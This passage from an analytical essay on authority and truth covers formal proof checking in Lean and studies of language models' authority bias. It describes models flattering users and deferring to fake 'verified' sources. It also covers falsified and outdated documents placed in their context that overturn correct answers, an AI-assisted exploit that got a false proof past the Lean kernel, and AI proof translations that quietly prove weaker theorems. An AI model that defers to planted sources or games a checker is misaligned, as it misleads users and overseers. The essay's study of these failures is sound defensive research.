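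The strength of that evidence depends on how complete the record is. Suppose the texts alone make a judge 80% sure that a document has been replaced, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose too that the register has no false entries but lists only a random half of the real replacements. A missing entry is then half as likely for a replaced document as for one still in force, so it should halve the odds to 2 to 1, leaving the judge 67% sure. If the register lists 99% of replacements, a missing entry should cut the odds to 1 to 25, leaving the judge only about 4% sure.

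An entry reporting that a document has been replaced is much stronger evidence than a missing entry. If the register never falsely reports a replacement, one such entry is enough to show that the document has been replaced, however many other entries are missing. Even a badly incomplete register is therefore useful, as long as the judge does not take a missing entry to mean that the document is current.

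Nobody told the judges how complete the register was, and Shah and colleagues accept that trusting it was defensible. Passing the answer without mentioning that the texts suggested otherwise is harder to defend. They also suggest that, after a warning, the judges switched from relying on the register to relying on the texts, instead of weighing the two. The return of the false alarms fits that explanation, but careful weighing could produce it too. If a judge was 80% sure that a decoy had been replaced, and then learned that it was missing from a register that listed only half of replacements, the judge should still be 67% sure and might reasonably flag it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask judges for probabilities, vary the stated completeness of the register between 50% and 99%, and check whether the probabilities change by about the right amount.

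## Mathematics: why acceptance does not make a theorem true

In January 1897 a member of Indiana's House of Representatives introduced a bill to give the state a "new mathematical truth". The bill came from Edward Goodwin, a country doctor who believed he had squared the circle and who offered to let Indiana's schools teach his method royalty-free. It gives the ratio of a circle's diameter to its circumference as five-fourths to four, which makes pi 3.2, though another passage implies that pi is 4. The House passed it by 67 votes to 0. Clarence Waldo, a mathematics professor from Purdue University, happened to be there during the House debate and briefed the senators afterwards. They made fun of the bill and postponed it indefinitely.

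If the Senate had passed the bill, a fence around a circular field 100 metres across would still have needed about 314 metres of wire, and a farmer who bought 320 would have had nearly six metres left over. The legislature could, however, have ordered surveyors to multiply every diameter by 3.2. Then 320 metres would have been the correct entry on an Indiana form, as a status fact about the state's paperwork.

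### A published proof that few accept

A journal's acceptance of a proof does not make the theorem true, as the dispute over the abc conjecture shows. Mathematical journals may seem a better candidate for constitutive authority than legislatures because they ask experts to check a proof before publishing it.

The conjecture is about sums a + b = c in which the three whole numbers have no common factor. Take every prime that divides a, b or c, multiply these primes together once each, and call the product d. Usually d is bigger than c. An exception is 1 + 8 = 9, where the primes are 2 and 3, so d is only 6. According to the conjecture, exceptions by any real margin are rare: for every ε > 0, only finitely many such sums have

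c > d^(1 + ε)

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences, posted a proof that ran to hundreds of pages and depended on a new theory Mochizuki had developed. Few mathematicians could follow it. In 2018 two German number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing it with Mochizuki and came away convinced that it had a gap at Corollary 3.12, which compares quantities across several copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that relating the copies to each other consistently makes the crucial inequality too weak to prove anything interesting. Mochizuki replied that they had merged copies that the theory has to keep apart.

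A journal accepted the proof in 2020. It was the house journal of Mochizuki's own institute, and Mochizuki was its editor in chief, as Yirka (2020) reported in *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)*. Mochizuki took no part in the decision, but his connection to the journal still makes the acceptance weaker evidence that the proof is right. Neither that connection nor any objection from Scholze changes the proof's status as published.

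The theorem's standing did not change. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit writes in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that no valid proof is known, whatever readers might see in a journal, and describes the remaining believers as a small circle based in Kyoto and Nottingham. Woit is openly partisan, but most number theorists reject the proof too. Another of his posts, *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, mentions another claimed proof, by Kirti Joshi, which has not ended the argument either.

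Mochizuki now hopes to make progress by writing the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and has called this an important goal (Mochizuki, 2025). By April 2026 there was skeletal code for the disputed step. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents this code and suggests that Lean is useful for communication as well as verification. Code that assumes the earlier parts of the theory and derives Corollary 3.12 from them would prove only that the corollary follows from those parts. A complete Lean proof of the conjecture would leave little room to argue about whether the computer had checked the right thing, because the conjecture itself takes only a few lines to state.

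Some people say that acceptance settles whether a theorem has been proved. O'Neil (2012) wrote in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that "proof is a social construct". On this view, an argument becomes a proof only when its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and convincing them is the author's job. That is a reasonable way to use the word "proof", and it gives mathematicians collectively a kind of constitutive authority over what counts as proved, but not over what is true. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890. Kempe had a proof for those eleven years by O'Neil's definition, though never by a stricter one. Four colours were enough the whole time, although nobody could prove it until 1976.

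Experts can also accept a theorem that is false. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist, published one with Mikhail Kapranov. The mathematician Carlos Simpson argued against it in 1998, but Voevodsky believed it until 2013. By then he was a leading advocate of checking proofs by computer.

### What a proof checker does

In Lean, a theorem goes through five steps.

1. Somebody writes the statement in Lean's formal language, with a definition of every term that the standard library lacks.
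2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, usually with the help of *tactics*, small programs that fill in routine steps.
3. Lean expands this into a proof object, which spells out every inference.
4. A small program called the *kernel* compares each inference with a fixed list of rules and rejects the proof if any of them fails.
5. Lean can then list the axioms, or starting assumptions, on which the proof relies.

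Lean's kernel alone determines whether a proof is accepted. A bug in a tactic may produce an invalid proof, but the kernel should reject it. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that users can export the proof object and recheck it with a separate program.

The kernel itself can still have bugs. According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that the kernel accepted. It exploited a missing check, as de Moura (2026) explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

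An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the disproof. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a critical post on a blog about logic and computing, compares such checkers to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere, only for it to break down along with the first. Its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura, Lean's creator, draws a milder conclusion, because the disproof depended on two unrelated bugs in two programs. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have caught the error. Both points are fair and support using several checkers and keeping them current.

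Lean now comes with four extra kernels, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it is consistent, meaning that everything it accepts holds in a model built from set theory. That proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked it. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have faults, so there is also a version in a different programming language. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in November 2026, con-leche was among the tools people used to recheck it, according to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026). Each of these steps reduces what a user has to take on trust, but users still have to trust something.

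### Is it the right theorem?

Even if a kernel never made a mistake, only people could judge whether a formal statement matches the theorem they intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line formal version that looks right but is false. It uses "natural numbers" where it needs "positive whole numbers", and Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

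In this case the kernel would reveal the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A formal statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous. Suppose someone announces a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, but submits a formal proof that there are infinitely many pairs of odd numbers that differ by two. The kernel accepts the proof, and the theorem is true, but it isn't the theorem that was announced.

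Something similar, though far less blatant, happened with the large batch of AI-written papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" at the top of the paper could easily have assumed it did.

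Some checks can be automatic. Lean's Comparator tool takes one file stating the intended theorem and another containing the proof, so whoever writes the proof cannot substitute an easier theorem unnoticed. Somebody must still read the first file to check that it states the theorem correctly.

A Lean check may also miss errors in the accompanying paper's argument. When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, the kernel can accept the result even if the system has replaced a faulty step with a sound one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and found that they do not match. The mismatch doesn't undermine the formal theorem, but it could mislead a student who learns the argument from the paper.

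### What the Yang–Mills committee added

The clearest example of this division of labour is OpenAI's computer-checked proof, also from October 2026, that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a rigorous construction in four dimensions. OpenAI gave the proof to five outside experts. On 27 October they announced that they would not publish its 1,147 pages until they had checked them, despite appeals from mathematicians (Lausson, *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*, 2026). A week later they were comparing the proof's formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They began to release the material around 10 November, though part was still missing (Lausson, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, 2026).

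By then the kernel had checked that the formal proof was valid. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was whether the formal theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. At first the theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The experts also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a fault no kernel could have detected.

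The committee's approval is excellent evidence that the definitions are right, but only evidence. If somebody showed that a quite different theory also passes the stronger tests, the five experts would have to reconsider. Their only constitutive authority was over when to release the files they held, and they decided to stop using it. On 25 November they released all the remaining files, marked as unassessed, and said that the physics community should decide whether such delays are acceptable.

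### What mathematicians do get to decide

Physicists do have a say in what "Yang–Mills theory" means, and mathematicians have a similar say over their own terms. In 1914 Derrick Norman Lehmer published a famous table of primes that began with 1. Today's definition excludes 1, mainly for convenience. If 1 were prime, then 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 would all be prime factorisations of 6, and the theorem that every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation would need the words "ignoring 1s". Mathematicians changed the correct answer to "Is 1 prime?" by changing the definition, without discovering anything new about 1.

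Conventions still differ on whether 0 is a natural number. The international standard for mathematical notation and Lean both include it, while many number theory textbooks start from 1. The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem would be true in those textbooks, because the same words would make a different claim. The order of operations is also a convention. Most people learn that 2 + 3 × 4 is 14, but a calculator that works from left to right gives 20. The *Physical Review* journals' rule for authors is that multiplication comes before division, so 1/2x there means 1 divided by 2x. An editor can set the correct reading of a formula in the journal, but can't change the result of dividing 1 by 2x.

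Axioms are a harder case. Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. In hyperbolic geometry, which replaces the axiom about parallel lines, they add up to less, but neither result refutes the other. Lean's users normally allow three axioms beyond its basic rules. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets people treat related objects as a single object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number. The third, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an object of some kind given only that at least one exists. Constructive mathematicians reject the third because it provides no method for picking, but they can still agree that a theorem follows from all three.

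So which axioms a library permits is a status question, and its maintainers settle it. Philosophers disagree about whether the axioms are *true*. The standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers. Kurt Gödel, who proved half of this, thought that the hypothesis was still either true or false, and that mathematicians might one day find axioms that show which. Pluralists think that there are many equally good universes of sets, and that the hypothesis holds in only some of them. If Gödel was right, a community could choose the wrong axioms. If the pluralists are right, it has more freedom to choose and fewer ways to be wrong. Both sides accept that once the definitions, axioms and rules of inference are fixed, nobody decides what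 follows from them.

### Does 68 + 57 = 125 because people agree that it does?

Some readers of Ludwig Wittgenstein deny even that. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to count up in twos but, after 1,000, continues with 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that this is going on in the same way as before. The question is what makes the teacher right.

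Saul Kripke sharpened the puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57, and you now work out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. If you meant quus, the answer consistent with your past use is 5. It is surprisingly hard to find a fact that proves the sceptic wrong. You may have learned to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can ask what you meant by "count". You are disposed to answer 125, but people are also disposed to make mistakes, so what you are disposed to say may not be what you ought to say. Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about you alone settles which function you meant. On his account, people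 credit you with meaning addition because your answers agree with theirs.

If correct addition rests on communal agreement, the contrast between a court and a mathematician may not hold, because mathematicians together would resemble a very large court. In a 1959 paper, Michael Dummett attributed to Wittgenstein the especially radical view that even people who have accepted the axioms and the rules make a fresh decision each time they count a step as following from the last one. On that view, acceptance is part of what makes a theorem correct.

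One reply is that this confuses two kinds of agreement. Kripke warned that his account does not define a sum as whatever answer most people would give. It concerns when we may say that someone means addition, and people who mean addition find 68 + 57 by adding, not by asking what others would answer. Wittgenstein wrote that human beings agree in the language they use, which is different from agreeing in their opinions. If everybody started answering 5, they would have begun to use "plus" to mean something else. The sceptic can ask what we mean by "something else", but that doubt applies to every word in every subject, so it is not a special problem for mathematics.

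Other philosophers deny that the puzzle arises. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued that a rule needs nothing further to connect it to its correct applications, because somebody who thinks that "add 2" leads from 1,000 to 1,004 has not understood it. David Lewis argued that some meanings are more natural than others and that words have the natural ones unless people's use of them points elsewhere, which favours addition over quus. Lewis's reply works only if naturalness is a fact about the world and not about us, which a determined sceptic won't grant.

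Dummett's reading has trouble with calculations that nobody has done. Most people would say that two thousand-digit numbers have a definite product even if no person or machine has ever multiplied them. On this radical view, they have none until somebody works it out and others accept the result. Yet people who do the calculation separately, by quite different methods, will get the same digits. Shared training may explain why people use the same method in the same way, but it is a poor explanation of why different methods agree.

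Even if the objection succeeds, law and arithmetic still differ. The sceptic's question applies equally to a court's ruling, since somebody has to know what counts as obeying "no scooters in the park". Law would therefore rest on the same communal agreement as arithmetic, but it would also have courts, which arithmetic would not. No official could change the sum of 68 and 57, and Indiana's legislature and the editors in Kyoto would be as powerless as before. Disputes would also end differently. When Heawood showed that Kempe's proof had a hole, mathematicians gave up the proof, whereas a lawyer who shows that a supreme court misread a statute has not changed what the law now requires. The community as a whole might be unable to get addition wrong, but any person or institution we could cite as an authority still could.

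### When a language model writes the proof

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, apply Kripke's puzzle more narrowly. A language model learns from a finite set of examples, so it may have picked up a pattern that matches addition in every case anyone has checked but differs elsewhere. It might treat 2 + 2 as 4 except on line 1,389 of a proof. A human colleague could in principle do the same, but people share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge in this way, while models have often gone wrong in strange places. Tanswell and Berg conclude that a good record, however long, cannot give a model's proof the kind of justification that mathematics demands. They compare such a record to a test that can raise the probability that a large number is prime as high as we like without proving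 that it is.

People can check the proofs, but Tanswell and Berg think this gets harder as models improve. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which the machine does the thinking and a human watches for errors. Mathematicians who referee a colleague's paper often check the main ideas and trust the routine parts. A model can make mistakes anywhere, including in the routine parts, and its style is just as confident when it does. Staying alert for errors also gets harder as they become rarer.

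They also don't think Lean solves the problem if a language model first translates the written proof into Lean. The translation might add an assumption or make the theorem trivial, and the kernel would then accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

Much of this quickly became outdated. When a model writes its proof directly in Lean, for a statement that people have checked, a mistaken idea of addition does no harm, because Lean's kernel will reject line 1,389. Tanswell and Berg could answer that this still means trusting a machine. Philosophers had the same argument about the four-colour theorem, whose 1976 proof relied on a computer to check a huge number of cases. Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen the whole proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that traditional proofs also depend on somebody having calculated correctly, which is a matter of experience too. If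 they are right, the main difference between the kernel and a careful colleague is that the kernel makes fewer mistakes.

The worry about translation has held up better, as the Yang–Mills theorem showed. The company Axiom produced another AI-written proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. Stating the theorem in Lean takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Xena suggests that the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Lean accepted the proof. This makes sense for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, because a wrong definition would probably have made it false and therefore impossible to prove. It is much weaker evidence for a new theorem, because a wrong definition may have made the theorem easier to prove.

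## How models respond when an authority is cited

People often cite a doctor, a lawyer or a web page when they ask a language model a question. To measure how much this sways a model, researchers ask a question with a known answer, add that some authority endorses a particular answer, and check whether the model's answer changes. *Authority bias* is a model's tendency to adopt a wrong answer because a high-status source endorses it.

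### The physician and the first-year student

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 fairly small open models on multiple-choice questions from four datasets, one in algebra, one in law and two in medicine. Each question appeared nine times, once alone and eight times with an added line giving the answer that someone favoured. That person held one of four ranks, which ran from first-year student to board-certified physician in medicine, from high-school student to professor in mathematics, and from undergraduate to senior legal counsel in law. At each rank, the person endorsed the right answer once and a wrong answer once.

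The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Endorser | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54% | 54% |
| First-year medical student | 42% | 52% |
| Third-year medical student | 49% | 51% |
| Chief medical resident | 66% | 45% |
| Board-certified physician | 92% | 19% |

Higher-ranked authorities generally had larger effects in the other models and subjects too. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the DeepSeek model also became more confident, although most of its answers were now wrong.

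The model's score falls to 19% when the physician is wrong, but real physicians are not wrong every time. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, whether or not the model finds the question hard. The model would then score about 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 19% ≈ 77%, compared with 54% on its own. Listening to the physician raises the model's score as long as the physician is right more than about 48% of the time.

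The model's response to the first-year student is harder to defend. The model's accuracy fell by 13 points when the student endorsed the *right* answer and hardly changed when the student endorsed a wrong one, as if the student's choice were a reason to avoid an answer. Two of Google's Gemma models showed a milder version of this pattern. A first-year student probably does better than chance, so the endorsement should count slightly in an answer's favour.

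Endorsements changed the models' answers most often in mathematics, which surprised Mammen and colleagues because it is the most objective of the three subjects. The likely explanation is that the models were mostly guessing. Without an endorsement, they scored between 18% and 36% on the five-option algebra questions, so they often had no answer of their own to give up. Llama 3.1 8B scored the same whether a professor endorsed the right answer or a wrong one.

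The researchers read each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the option letters, without letting it write anything first. This made guessing more likely. Reasoning models normally work through a problem in writing before they answer, so the experiment cannot support the paper's claim that they remain susceptible despite their reasoning.

### Trusting sources and agreeing with users

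Developers have worked to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with whatever its user says. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested whether models that resist their users also resist other sources. They asked eight models trivia questions and let them answer in their own words. They then added a note attributing a different, incorrect answer to "the verified source."

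In seven of the eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been right without it. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 were at the low end and Grok 4.20 at the high end. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 0.6% of its answers, though about a quarter of its replies were unusable. In the five open models, the researchers also varied the note's wording. A hedged suggestion had the least effect and a "verified" source the most, so the models were responding to the claim of authority as well as to the note's presence.

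When the user instead claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer, Grok's rate of wrong answers rose by 1 percentage point, compared with 80 for the verified source. The user's claim had no harmful effect on GPT-5.4, while the source raised its rate of wrong answers by 35 points. The gap was smaller in some open models, and OLMo 2 responded about equally to both.

The two notes differ in wording as well as speaker, since "verified" is stronger than "pretty sure". A model also has good reason to trust a verified source more than an anonymous user who claims expertise. How much more depends on how reliable the source is and how sure the model was to begin with. Suppose a verified source is right 95% of the time and there are only two possible answers. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly without a note, so on a typical question the odds were about 12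 to 1 in favour of its own answer. The source's word gives odds of 19 to 1 for the other answer, so switching would be reasonable, but only just. Gemini was right 97% of the time, which gives odds of about 31 to 1, so it should normally have kept its answer.

The average flip rates alone do not show how much of the deference was excessive. A model should defer to a note when it is guessing the length of a river, but not when it is certain who wrote *Hamlet*. To separate the two cases, researchers could sort the questions by the model's initial confidence and check whether it mainly changes the answers it was less sure of.

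### Separating the two inside the model

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average these lists over many prompts of one kind and subtract the average for another kind. The result is a *direction*, a pattern that marks the difference between the two kinds of prompt. If h is a list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, they can remove the direction by replacing h with

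h − (h · v) v

and then see how the model's answers change.

Kumar and Chopra built a source direction by comparing prompts in which a source endorsed a wrong answer with prompts in which nobody did, and they built a user direction the same way. If models had a single mechanism for giving in, removing either direction should have reduced agreement with sources and with users equally. The table shows the change in agreement with wrong answers, in percentage points.

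| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answers from a source | Wrong answers from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −78 | +8 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo 3.1 | User | 0 | −34 |

In all three models, removing the user direction left most of the deference to sources in place, which suggests that developers need to test for the two failures separately. Removing the source direction separated them less completely. In OLMo 3.1, it reduced agreement with users as much as removing the user direction did.

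These differences are surprising because the two directions are nearly the same, with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Kumar and Chopra suggest that a large shared part represents that somebody has endorsed an answer, and a small remaining part represents who did. They have not isolated the shared part, but another of their experiments fits this account. Without changing the prompt, they shifted only the part of the activations that distinguishes a source from a user, which removed more than half of the gap between the models' responses to the two.

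The method did not work on every model. In OLMo 2, removing a direction for the model's ordinary assistant persona reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source direction, so the researchers could not tell the two effects apart. In Gemma 4, they found no direction that reliably changed the model's behaviour. They could not examine the internals of the three commercial models.

Mammen and colleagues built a direction from correct answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, without naming either. Subtracting this direction made models less likely to follow a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer. A model's response to the word "physician" therefore seems to rely on some of the same internal processes as its response to expert-sounding prose.

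In the trivia experiment, removing a general authority direction cut Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources from 43% to 5%, but GPT-OSS's fell only from 60% to 44%. The researchers detected no loss of accuracy on general tests, though their samples were too small to rule out losses of 6 to 14 points. They also did not test whether the models could still learn from a correct source, which matters because a model that ignored every source would score perfectly on their main measure but be useless for looking things up.

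### Forged regulations

The text of a regulation can determine the correct answer, whereas a trivia source can only report it. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested seven models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing, correcting or extending it. The models answered first from memory, then with the real texts of both acts, and then with texts that another model had subtly falsified.

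One question is which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had just replaced the rules for saithe, but an older one still governed herring. The falsified version adds the word "UNIFORM" to the new regulation's title, inserts a clause that extends it to all fishing voyages, and moves the herring provisions to another part of the text, but it doesn't state the wrong answer outright.

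For comparison, the researchers used MedQA with background passages that a language model had written, and falsified those passages too. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the open models in order of size.

| Model | Law: memory | Law: real text | Law: falsified | Medicine: memory | Medicine: sound passage | Medicine: falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 44 | 80 | 18 | 64 | 67 | 11 |
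| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 86 | 20 | 67 | 68 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 68 | 32 | 63 | 64 | 12 |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53 | 87 | 20 | 68 | 69 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54 | 88 | 14 | 81 | 83 | 52 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63 | 93 | 13 | 84 | 86 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 | 98 | 14 | 87 | 90 | 19 |

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority. The legal results fit that conclusion, since the two GPT-OSS models and Gemini did best with real texts but worst with falsified ones. But in medicine, the two GPT-OSS models resisted false authority far better than any of the smaller models. The larger open models also come from a different developer than the smaller ones, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

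It is also unclear how far the legal results show a fault in the models. These are status questions, so the falsified text would have helped make the answer correct if it had been genuine. A forged regulation can't do that, but a model with no other copy can only compare it with what it learned in training. The prompt warned that details might be misleading but didn't indicate which ones. A lawyer given the same forged pages and no access to a library would probably get many of the answers wrong too.

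Relying on the text is a good policy overall if enough of the texts are genuine. Gemini does better reading the legal texts than answering from memory as long as at least 68% of them are genuine, and an official database easily meets that threshold. In medicine the threshold is 96%, because a sound passage raised Gemini's score by only 3 points and a falsified one lowered it by 68 points. By this measure, Gemini's trust in the text was riskier in medicine than in law.

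### Does medical truth stand still?

Four of the seven models resisted misleading texts less well in medicine than in law, and Gemini did only slightly better in medicine. The comparison assumes that medical knowledge reflects a mostly stable physical reality, whereas legal truth depends on the place, the date and the rank of the source. If that stability protected models against misleading texts, they should have resisted better in medicine.

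Another difference is that the EU acts contain the answer to each question, while the medical passages supply background to a patient's case. That difference, rather than one between law and medicine as fields, may explain why real legal texts raised scores by 21 to 36 points and sound medical passages by only 1 to 3.

The premise confuses what is true of a disease with what doctors are supposed to do about it, which committees regularly change. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions whose official answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. One medical example is the once-standard recommendation to routinely give beta-blockers after a heart attack to patients whose hearts still pump normally, which later guidance withdrew or narrowed.

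A model first answered the questions without help. For each one it got right, it then received an outdated document, based on a real official source, that supported the old answer. The table shows how often the document made the model's answer wrong.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
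| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Every model did worst on medicine out of the four subjects. This does not support the view that medical knowledge is more stable than legal knowledge, though it does not prove the reverse, since the questions may differ in difficulty. Medicine, like law, has both status and merits questions. If the guideline on beta-blockers changes overnight, the answer to the status question of what it recommends changes too, but the answer to the merits question of whether the drugs prevent deaths in these patients stays the same.

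The rates in the table overstate the models' own tendency to defer, because the prompt labeled the outdated document the "most current" one and instructed the model to follow it over any conflicting prior knowledge. With a neutral label and no such instruction, an outdated medical document still overturned 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's correct answers and 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Adding the instruction raised these figures to 75% and 66%. The "most current" label made no detectable difference once the instruction was included.

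These four models date from 2024, but a better model was also vulnerable. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly on its own, but changed 74 of those answers when shown an outdated document.

### The same document on a different date

When Ahmed and colleagues instead gave models up-to-date medical documents, the models answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly. They could read and use the documents, but they often failed to work out whether a document still applied.

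To test this directly, the researchers took 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old rule lost its force. They gave a model the same old document twice, changing only the date on which it had to answer. The rule was still in force on the first date but had already been superseded on the second, so the model should give the old answer the first time and the new answer the second.

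When the prompt gave only the dates, the two large models made the switch on 6 or 7 of the 50 questions. If it also stated when the old rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B made the switch on all 50 and Llama 3.1 70B on at least 47. The two small models improved much less.

The first result is not entirely the models' fault, because a document's date does not show when its rule ended. For example, nobody could tell from the date on the *Chevron* judgment that the Supreme Court would overrule it forty years later. The models had to know about the change or infer it. The second result is more informative because it shows that the large models could apply a stated period of validity almost perfectly.

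The researchers then looked for the cause inside the two large models. They took the activations at the answering date from the prompt where the rule was in force and copied them into the prompt where it was not. This alone shifted the model's preference back towards the old answer. The parts of the network that carried the effect also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, so the models seem to use a general ability to compare rather than a special mechanism for expired rules.

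A model can also identify a document as out of date and still follow it. When asked, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded. But it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones, so it may have a general bias against advice that looks old. A company that runs a document search should record when each rule started and stopped applying. Favouring newer documents reduced the error by only 5 to 10 points when the dates were accurate, and by little when they were missing.

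### Finding the ruling that counts

Sometimes the information about supersession is in the text, but a reader has to find it. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave five models the full opinions from 236 instances in which the US Supreme Court explicitly overruled its own precedents, and asked them to name every case the Court had overruled. The median opinion was about 17,600 words long.

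Gemini 2.5 Pro managed this for 73% of the opinions and GPT-5 for 71%, while the other three models got between 1% and 33%. Accuracy depended on the period:

| Date of the overruling | Number | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 35% | 65% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 54% | 72% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 82% | 75% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language and a lack of old opinions in the training data. Another possible explanation is that the training data contained the answers to some of the recent cases, because lawyers and journalists have written so much about them. The first row contains only 17 overrulings, so GPT-5's 35% is six correct answers. Gemini's decline is small enough to be due to chance.

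The researchers also asked the models, as a yes-or-no question, whether one case had overruled another. The correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 scored 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42%, mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. When the researchers swapped the two cases, so that the older one would have had to overrule the newer, both models scored 100%. But the correct answer was now always no, so a model could get full marks by always answering no. Qwen3 scored 1% on the first version and 97% on the second, which is close to what a model that always answered no would score. A better test would mix true and false claims in which the newer case is always the one said to overrule the older.

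Those models came out in 2025, and newer ones read long documents better. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested for a different weakness, which is choosing an answer when the required authority is missing. It used 5,314 passages from US court opinions in which a judge cites a case, and the model had to choose the holding the judge was citing it for. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right choice was "none of these".

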